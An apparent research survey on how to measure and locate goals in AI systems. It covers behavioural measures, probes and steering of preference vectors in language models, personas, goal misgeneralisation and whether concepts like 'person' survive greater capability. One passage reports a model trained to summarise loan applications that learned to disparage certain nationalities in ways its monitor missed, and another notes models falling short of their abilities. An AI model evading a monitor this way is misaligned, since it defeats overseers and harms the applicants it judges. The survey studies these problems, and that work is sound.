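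A thermostat alone is not an agent by this test, because it would still switch the device on when the room is cold if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. For the same reason, they generally count the training of an AI system as an agent, but not the fixed policy that training produces. A language model with fixed weights could still pass the test if it changes its behaviour when someone tells it that a command now has the opposite effect.

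The results still depend on the observer's choices, however. If the researcher leaves the cheese out of the model, for example, Kenton and colleagues' method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the method also depends on labelling some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as *mechanisms*. Removing these labels can leave a causal model with no agent in it. The method also gives only a yes or no answer, whereas MEG allows for degrees.

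### Missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures fail even in simple cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is following an optimal strategy. They conclude that any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. They raise the same problem for a stone, which can't move, and for a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

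MEG handles all of these cases. If nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, every policy has the same average score, and the most random policy with that score is to move at random. That policy predicts the mouse's moves no better than random guessing, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but object that zero is then also the highest possible MEG, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but they are equal because none of them is goal-directed towards it at all.

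The black hole example shows why it is important to specify the utility function. If the observer's utility function depends only on whether the mouse falls in, MEG is zero by the same argument. If it also depends on which way the mouse went before it fell, MEG can be positive.

The objection about how precisely to specify a goal is much harder to answer, and none of MEG's propositions answers it. Someone who wins a tennis match easily may have wanted to win, to win by a large margin or to win quickly. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly ask whether the mouse would accept cream cheese, or the legal right to the cheese. The problem also arose in CliffWorld. When the goal the researchers had set included three squares, a narrower goal scored twice as high, 33.6 against 16.8. Anyone who inferred the goal from the highest score would have been wrong about what the researchers had optimised the policy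 to do.

Experiments can rule out some of these rival goals, but there will always be others that nobody has tested. For many purposes this doesn't matter. To predict whether a mouse will eat the cheese in the larder, we don't need to know whether it would accept cream cheese. The problem is more serious for an AI system whose possible goals would lead to different behavior only in rare and dangerous situations.

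Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real agents respond to one another. They imagine two mice that can smell the cheese and see each other's choices. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. This produces loops of cause and effect that the models behind MEG don't allow. Game theory can be used to analyse such loops, but this requires strong assumptions about how the mice reason, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Kenton and colleagues' method can represent several agents, but it wrongly identifies a human and a robot with the same utility function as a single agent. It would presumably do the same with two mice that were working together.

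From this, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. Their premise is largely right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a measurement of a relation can still be right or wrong, as with the velocity of the passenger on the train. Once we specify the variables, the utility function and the situations, the mouse's score is 0.19 no matter who calculates it.

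They suggest instead watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations, by looking for features such as persistence. This would help with interacting agents, since a simulation can include as many as needed. But the observer would still have to make choices, because calling a system persistent requires specifying what it persists in doing.

### Separating effort from ability

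MEG doesn't distinguish a mouse that sometimes misjudges where the cheese is from one that sometimes isn't hungry. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure to tell such cases apart. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its abilities and resources for a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

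If the mouse finds the cheese 80 percent of the time and its senses allow it to do no better, its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If it could find the cheese every time but still finds it only 80 percent of the time, its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

In March and April 2025 they tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all far weaker than today's best. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent of the block's height. The model could measure each block any number of times, and averaging four measurements of the same block would halve the error.

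Everitt and colleagues first tested a model's capability by having it estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated 10,000 towers that the model might have built if it had measured as accurately while building a tower, and compared these with the towers it actually built. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them.

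Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall may have been due to chance. Goal-directedness was also clearly different from skill. In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height while 20 percent of their actions went wrong and Wikipedia passages occasionally interrupted them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly as instructed, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

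The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks and, with a few exceptions, in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This is some evidence that the score reflects the model and not just its fit to one task, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues think that establishing this would require hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

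The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also makes little effort when someone tests its abilities, it will look less able and more goal-directed than it is. Developers also sometimes train models to keep their answers short, which discourages repeated measurements and may explain a low score. The method only measures effort towards a goal in the model's instructions, so it can't reveal goals that nobody gave the model.

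*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also separates ability from goal-directedness, by first testing an agent's capabilities and then varying its environment. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A test in an unchanging environment could easily have missed this effect.

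### Predicting behaviour in new situations

People want to know an AI system's goals largely so that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that behaviour alone often can't support such predictions. This holds even when the observer knows the AI's goal, the AI always does what it believes will best achieve that goal, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

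Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure affects how well the treatments work, and hidden factors such as fitness affect both blood pressure and recovery. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds among patients with high and low blood pressure. A hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. The AI might have either of the following models of the world.

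| | Success of A with the second drug | Success of B with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| World model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| World model 2 | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that the AI and the observer have seen, but an AI with model 1 would choose B and an AI with model 2 would choose A. This is possible because patients whose blood pressure is naturally at that level may differ in other ways from patients whose blood pressure a drug has changed.

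Bellot and colleagues calculate that the AI may believe B's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher. Before watching the AI, the observer could say only that the difference was between −100 and +100 points. The AI's behaviour has narrowed the range, but not enough to rule out either treatment. In general, predictions are easier if the new condition was already common where the observer watched the AI. If the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

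Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in familiar conditions. Under one definition, a decision is fair if it would have been equally good for someone had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never conclude from an AI's behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

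Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the medical AI has learned to pursue its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90 percent of patients who really recover also count as healthy by the AI's standard. The AI may now believe that B is anywhere from 64 points worse than A to 82 points better. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to real recovery, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any preference it might have with the second drug.

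These results don't contradict the theorem, which Richens also helped prove, that competent general agents must contain a world model. That theorem assumes researchers can give an agent any goal within a single environment, whereas the medical AI pursues one goal and then its environment changes. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can predict more by watching an AI in several environments, or by knowing something about its world model's structure.

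## What is found inside systems that behave as if they had goals

Even if a goal has predicted everything an AI system has done so far, Shah objects that the intentional stance gives no reason to expect it to predict what the system will do in untested situations. In the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, a system does something new and harmful because it is pursuing the wrong goal. A goal that only summarises past behaviour gives no reason to expect this. Shah thinks the reason has to come from somewhere else, such as how the system works or what kinds of solution training tends to find.

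A defender of the stance can accept this. They can reply that the stance defines what we mean by an agent, and so identifies what we need to explain. On this view, we need to explain why a description in terms of goals would keep working in new conditions, and the explanation has to come from the system's internals.

A system's past behaviour can fit more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had fitted the training levels equally well, so a measure based on fit, such as MEG, couldn't have distinguished them. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system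 keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers didn't intend. Even the agent's behaviour on the new levels doesn't show whether it wanted to reach the end or just had a habit of running right.

### A map inside a language model

A language model processes text by converting each *token* (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then updating the list in a series of steps called *layers*. These numbers are the model's *activations*. They change with the text, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to infer some fact from the activations alone.

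In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for goals in GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. At each step, the model saw a text map of a grid, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose a direction to move. It chose the best available move 97.3 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 percent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so unlike the CoinRun agent, the model wasn't relying on a habit of going one way.

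When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, although its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Of its mistaken moves, 75 percent were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. Its moves could be explained by a second goal, a mistaken belief that it would need the key, or just a habit of collecting keys.

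The probes recovered an approximate version of the map. Each probe used the model's activations to classify every square as a wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position. The better of the two kinds of probe classified around 70 percent of squares correctly. It labelled the true goal square correctly 83 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

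Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from just before the model answered, it got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Using activations from before the model began to reason, it got the next five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about the model's moves beyond the next one.

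Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. They conclude that many errors came from a poor map, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal on a fairly open grid, so even a random move would often look right. The recovered map also misses information that the model seems to use. Of the moves that were wrong on that map, 87 percent were right on the real grid at the smallest size and 61 percent at the largest.

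### Information that a system has and information that it uses

A metal shelf expands slightly as a room warms up. Someone with a precise ruler could work out the temperature from the shelf's length, but the thermostat doesn't use the shelf. Similarly, a probe could find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two conditions that philosophers have proposed for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, and the system uses the state in dealing with the thing. An accurate probe is evidence only that the state meets the first condition.

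Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them and checking whether its behavior changes. In Chalmers's example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could recover the position of the pieces. They then altered the activations so that a probe would read a black piece as white. The network's moves became more appropriate to the altered board, so it was using the information about the pieces' positions.

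Arghal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in where the goal or the model was, so that the best move differed too. They copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did change it, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is much like giving it a different grid, so this doesn't isolate a representation of the goal. The single-layer failures don't show that the information was unused, because the model may hold it in several layers at once, as Arghal and colleagues suspect.

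Even proof that a model uses the goal square's location would not show what makes it go towards the square instead of away from it. A model told to avoid the square would also need to represent its location, and would use that information at every step. Like the theorems about world models, these probes mainly concern the information a system has about its surroundings.

### Reading a goal from the weights

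Rajcic and Søgaard looked at weights instead of activations. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then gave each network's weights to another classifier, which had to identify the task the network had learned. Neither this classifier nor a more flexible one did better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't directly encode goals, because too many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

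Networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, if a signal passes through two connections with weights of 2 and 3, the network multiplies it by 6. Weights of 1 and 6 do the same, and so do −2 and −3. Someone who looked at individual weights would see little in common between these networks.

But a network's weights determine what it does with any input. Unless the two tasks happened to have the same solution, we could run each network on examples of both and see which it sorted correctly, so the weights must contain the difference that the classifiers missed. The experiment suggests that a goal is hard to read from raw weights, but it doesn't show that there is nothing inside to find. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the result. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from pursuing a goal. Different networks can do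 the same thing in different ways, but the probes in the grid experiment avoided this problem because the researchers trained and tested them on a single model.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument from neuroscience. They cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked how far the animals had got through a task. A mouse that tracks its progress could reach the cheese without explicitly representing it. If AI systems work like this, researchers might find no stored goal even in a system that reliably completes its task. A realist could reply that a progress signal is also a structure inside the animal and helps explain its behavior.

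In an earlier study, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for goal-directedness in general rather than for a particular goal. They reasoned that a system is more goal-directed if it looks like the product of *sparse* rewards, which are given in only a few situations and take planning to reach. As a rough equivalent for language models, they trained some copies of a model to predict just one randomly chosen token in each text, and others to predict every token. A classifier could use the copies' activations to tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of maths problems from the one it was trained on. The two kinds of training therefore leave different traces, but predicting one random token requires no more planning than predicting all of them, so it is doubtful that the traces have much to do with goals.

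### Changing what a model prefers

Work on preferences provides better evidence of use. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 on tasks it hadn't seen.

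A probe of this kind identifies a direction in the space of possible activations. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the *preference vector*. To test whether Gemma used it, they added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. The model's chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 to about 99 percent, depending on the strength and sign of the change. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

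Gilg and colleagues also tried this on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted the model's utilities even better, with a correlation of 0.94, but changing the activations along the probe's direction didn't shift the model's choices nearly as much. They suggest that the method may have failed because Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts. Whatever the reason, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses what the probe has found.

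The result for Gemma is about as close as this research has come to finding a preference and changing it. But the same probe also gives different scores to true and false statements, so the vector may represent something broader than preference, such as approval. Gilg and colleagues' main tests also measured a single decision, which task the model chose, and not how hard it worked on that task. Zhou and Ackerman found that language models did not work noticeably harder for outcomes they preferred.

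Other researchers have found something more like a short-term plan. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude to continue a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Claude wrote a line that ended with "rabbit". A pattern of activations for that word appeared before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this pattern has the essential functions of an intention, because it comes before the action, guides it and brings about the outcome it represents. The intention is very small in scale, since it only needs to last until the end of a line.

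### What would count as wanting something?

How much these findings matter depends on what a desire is. *Interpretationists* share Dennett's view that a system has desires if attributing them to it successfully predicts what it does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to ChatGPT in 2025. As Beckmann and Butlin describe their account, the model as a whole behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of desires, but a model running in a single conversation can have one. On this account, its desires are to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals the prompt supplies.

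*Representationalists* also require internal states that play the roles of beliefs and desires. They can count the experiment on Gemma as evidence of something like a desire, but they can't tell from the experiment on Qwen whether the model has such states.

The two views can agree more easily about a *language agent*, a program that wraps a language model and stores its memories and goals as ordinary text. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses one that lived in a simulated town called Smallville and whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. The best candidate for its desire is a sentence in a file, which anyone can read without a probe. But the language model also has to treat that sentence as a reason to act, and whatever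 makes it do so is in the model's weights.

Chalmers wants to be able to read a model as easily as that file. He calls the project *propositional interpretability* because it looks for attitudes towards propositions, such as belief and desire. It has to identify whole propositions, because a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also has to identify the attitude, because believing that a war has begun is very different from having a war as a goal.

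Chalmers's long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods are far from this. Each standard probe finds only the proposition that researchers trained it to find, whereas developers most need to know about goals they didn't anticipate. Most work so far has also concerned beliefs and knowledge rather than goals. Like McCarthy, he would say that even a thermostat has a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind.

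A log would also have to distinguish goals from reflexes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

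They raise the same doubt about a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned to do this, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. A developer who improves the monitor needs to know which, because a model that plans may find another way to evade it.

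### Whose goal is it?

A goal that researchers find in a language model during one conversation may belong to a character the model is playing, a difficulty that does not arise with mice. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas points out that language models learn from text by many authors with different beliefs and desires. To continue a text well, a model has to infer what sort of person might have written it. If a text mentions the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, for example, the model has to predict what else someone who believed this would say. On this account, a model starts with no fixed set of beliefs or desires, and the context determines whose it will express.

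Developers train models to play a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make them play other characters, or *personas*. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be evil and applied the probe they had trained on the assistant. Harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points lower for the evil persona. The assistant's utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the evil persona's, yet the probe's predictions still had a weak positive correlation (0.24) with the evil persona's. The vector also controlled the choices of all six personas they tested. Gemma therefore seems to reuse some machinery to represent each character's preferences.

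Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that probes trained on different personas in Gemma were drawn towards a common set of preferences. One might expect this pattern if, as some people imagine, a single agent lies behind all of a model's personas. However, their method could have missed preferences that never affect which task the model chooses.

Beckmann and Butlin directly changed a persona in another model, Qwen 3 32B, after a conversation had gradually led it to describe itself as a conscious being. They left the text alone but moved the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns about 15 percent towards the ordinary assistant persona. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It described itself as a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change, and as a language model every time with it. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it shows that the current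 character depends partly on internal states carried over from earlier in the conversation.

When a persona changes in the middle of a conversation, one agent may have acquired new goals, or another agent may have taken its place. Beckmann and Butlin think there are serious arguments for both views. They also consider a third possibility, that the mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produces a persona wherever it appears, so every conversation with the assistant involves the same mind. The boundaries of the agent differ between these options, as with the thousand copies working on one software project.

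The choice of persona also limits what a safety test can establish. Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant in Qwen-3.5-122B with a version further trained to be sadistic. A probe trained on either one could barely predict the other's preferences. A detector of harmful preferences tested only on the assistant could therefore give no warning if training produced a different character.

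## Whether "agent" and "person" would keep their boundaries in a far more capable AI

Suppose researchers could read a goal such as "never harm a person" straight from a model's activations. They would still need to know what the model counts as a person, and whether it would go on counting the same things as it learned more. Learning more has changed people's own concepts in at least four ways:

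- *Kept and refined*: People talked about hot and cold long before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules. The explanation corrected a few judgements (metal feels colder than wood in the same room, but isn't) and left most of the others alone.
- *Split*: "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.
- *Dropped*: Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Later chemists explained burning by oxygen, and nothing in their theory corresponds to phlogiston.
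- *Left without a verdict*: The sun gives a time of day almost everywhere on Earth, but not at the North Pole, where it rises and sets once a year. Someone who knew everything about the Earth's rotation still couldn't work out what time it is there. Visitors just pick a time zone.

The first kind of change is acceptable to a developer who has told a machine not to harm people. After any of the others, the word "people" in that instruction might refer to two different things or to nothing, or there might be no answer to who counts as a person in the cases that matter.

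### When a goal outlives its description of the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent as facing an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is a machine that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms as definite objects, so it can no longer use the old definition to work out what to do.

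Temperature is also the standard example of a concept that survived a change of theory, because physicists found a way to define it in the new one. Even when a concept survives, a goal written in the old terms can stop working unless something translates the goal as well.

De Blanc tried to automate the translation. In his test case, a machine believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program looks for the translation that best preserves what each description predicts, both about what the machine will see and about where each move will take it. The best result from ten runs was:

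| Square in the new description | Matching square in the old description |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal carries over perfectly, since only the new right-hand end matches the old one. But if the machine had wanted to stand on old square 3, the same translation would have given new square 4 full value and new square 3, the middle square, about half. That half value comes entirely from the program's search for a good match, not from any decision by the programmers.

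Most people most of the time are like the end of the corridor, because any reasonable description of the world would pick them out. The worry is about cases like the middle square. De Blanc also considers defining a goal by the machine's own observations, which keep their meaning when its theories change, but he rejects this because the machine could then tamper with its sensors instead of changing the world. His own method, which he calls ad hoc, is too slow for large ontologies. It also assumes that the machine's sensors and movements stay the same, though a far more capable AI would probably have new ones.

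### When two minds must draw the same distinctions

A more capable machine might keep our distinctions because it needs them. Nayebi proves a version of this for two agents that meet three conditions. Both must do almost perfectly on the same tests, which are bets about what will happen after a series of actions. Neither agent's memory may keep distinctions that aren't needed for the confident bets. Whenever two histories require different confident bets, the tests must include one on which the right bets are opposite. The two memories then divide situations in the same way, although they may label them differently.

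Suppose two robots see a still figure under a blanket. The figure looks the same in three cases, and the robots can tell which case it is only from what they saw earlier.

| What the robots saw earlier | Chance that it answers a whisper | Chance that it has moved by morning |
|---|---|---|
| A man lay down but stayed awake | 95% | 99% |
| A man fell asleep | 5% | 98% |
| Someone put a shop dummy there | 0% | 0% |

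If the robots bet only on the whisper, the most compact memory has one label for both the sleeping man and the dummy. If they also bet on what happens by morning, they have to distinguish all three cases. One robot may store the labels as words and the other as numbers, but each can translate the other's labels.

A large gain in capability might change the tasks a machine faces. If it keeps all our tasks and gains new ones, its distinctions can only become finer, because any two cases that called for different bets still do. It could recover our categories by ignoring the extra distinctions. But if new tasks replace the old ones, the theorem no longer guarantees this. A machine that only designs alloys and never deals with people can do its work equally well if it treats a sleeping man as a dummy. The natural latent theorem has a similar restriction, since it assumes that both minds predict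 the same observations and divide them up in the same way.

Even a shared set of distinctions doesn't determine where a word's boundary lies. The two robots agree about all three cases, but their bets don't settle which of those cases the word "person" covers.

### Do neural networks converge?

Researchers can check whether existing networks come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this view, pictures and text are projections of one underlying world, and larger models trained on more varied data recover more of it.

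Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They used a language model to make the same kind of list from the captions, then measured the share of items that the two lists had in common. The lists from more capable language models overlapped more with those from vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this agreement is coarse. On the original collection, one pair of models scored 0.135, which means they shared between one and two of ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model might pick a car photographed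 from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours along with the collection, so the models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

Measurement problems also exaggerated the convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures give higher scores to networks that use more numbers to represent each item, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 80-layer networks allow 6,400, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that items no longer matched, and counted only similarity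 beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. The models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were.

The trend towards greater agreement in more capable models has held up better. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models with several sets of captions. With careful, detailed captions, a model's score on a broad knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with its agreement with a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 when they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, but only 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement. The best pairs of a vision and a language model shared just over three neighbours in ten, while two models of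 the same type shared about five.

These results suggest that different networks will agree about the clear cases of "agent" and "person", but they give less reason to expect agreement about the boundary. Whether someone in a permanent coma belongs with the sleeping or the dead is a question about fine structure, where Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement.

It is also unclear why networks converge. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that they share a semantic structure but sees no reason to treat it as an underlying reality like Plato's. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. A simpler explanation is that all these models learn from photographs, text and code that people made. The data cover what people thought worth recording, at the scale people live at and through instruments they designed.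 Satellite images and medical scans add variety, but people chose those too.

If this explanation is right, today's models may share our concept of a person because they learned it from us. A future system that learned mostly from its own experiments, or from other AI systems, would be less likely to keep it. Comparisons with the brain, such as those in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), can't settle whether the concept depends on learning from humans, because human brains share a biology and a world. A better test would be whether a capable system forms the same concept after learning from data no person had selected.

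### How models represent living things

Few researchers have studied how models represent agents or persons. The closest work concerns *animacy*, which is whether something is alive or can act on purpose.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, gave four small models unfinished sentences that called for either an animate or an inanimate word. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". In each model they found a set of connections that accounted for most of this distinction, and removing just the 20 most important almost abolished it. But these connections did not handle animacy in general. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the connections alone gave the right kind of answer 5 to 52 percent of the time, compared with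 84 to 94 percent for the complete models, so the models must also use other mechanisms. All the animate answers were words for people, such as "officer", so the experiment can't show how the models would classify a mouse or a robot.

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, compared how twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including space, time and animacy. Hong and colleagues then used the ratings to predict how listeners' brain activity would follow a storyteller's. Larger models came closer to the human results, but the biggest gaps were in animacy, emotion and socialness, which are probably the dimensions that matter most for recognising a person. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, which is far behind today's best, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

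### Three senses of "person"

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews research that found people judge minds on two separate scales, which psychologists call *agency* (planning and acting) and *experience* (sensing and feeling). In one study, participants rated eight AI systems, including Siri and a robot vacuum cleaner. They rated every system above a human fetus but below a frog on agency, and below the fetus on experience. Because people don't judge persons by agency alone, a machine could agree with us about which things are agents and still disagree about which are persons.

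"Person" has at least three senses. It can mean a living human organism. It can mean a continuing psychological subject, whose memories, character and aims connect one day to the next. Or it can mean someone who bears responsibility and can owe money, keep a promise or deserve blame. John Locke called "person" a "forensic" term because of this third sense. He thought the second and third senses go together, because people answer for what they are conscious of having done.

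In ordinary life, all three senses apply to the same individuals. The woman who signed the contract has one body and one set of memories, and she owes the debt. A machine that learned the word from ordinary cases could have learned any of the three senses, and only unusual cases would show which. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun could have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

Suppose Ada owes a bank £1,000, and technicians copy her brain onto a computer so accurately that the copy has all her memories and talks just as she does. There is still only one living human, but there are now two psychological continuations of Ada, and each remembers taking out the loan. They can't both be the same individual as the earlier Ada, because they are not the same individual as each other. Examining the copy would not reveal whether it owes £1,000, £500 or nothing.

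To predict what the two will do, a machine would need to know Ada's memories and habits and what each has experienced since the copying. It would never need to decide which one is Ada. That question matters for predicting what the bank will do, but then the machine is predicting how people will apply their rules.

**A merged mind.** Suppose Ada and Ben link their brains so closely that memories and intentions pass between them as easily as they do within one head. They are still two living humans, but an observer might predict them better as one decision-maker with two bodies. If the link were slow and narrow, treating them as two would work better. The degree of merging is something an observer could measure, as with the group of AI agents working on one software project.

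Measurement wouldn't settle who is responsible if Ben stole a car before the link. When two companies merge, the law usually makes the merged company liable for the debts of both. Lawmakers chose this rule, partly because creditors would otherwise lose their money. They would also have to choose a rule for Ada and Ben, and that choice would be harder because nobody can punish the merged mind for the theft without also punishing Ada.

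When a model plays a persona, there is no living human, and people disagree about whether there is a continuing subject. The hardware is a poor candidate because, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, a company may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. The service may also switch to a different model partway through. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers identifies the thing we talk to with the thread of the conversation, which would survive the switch.

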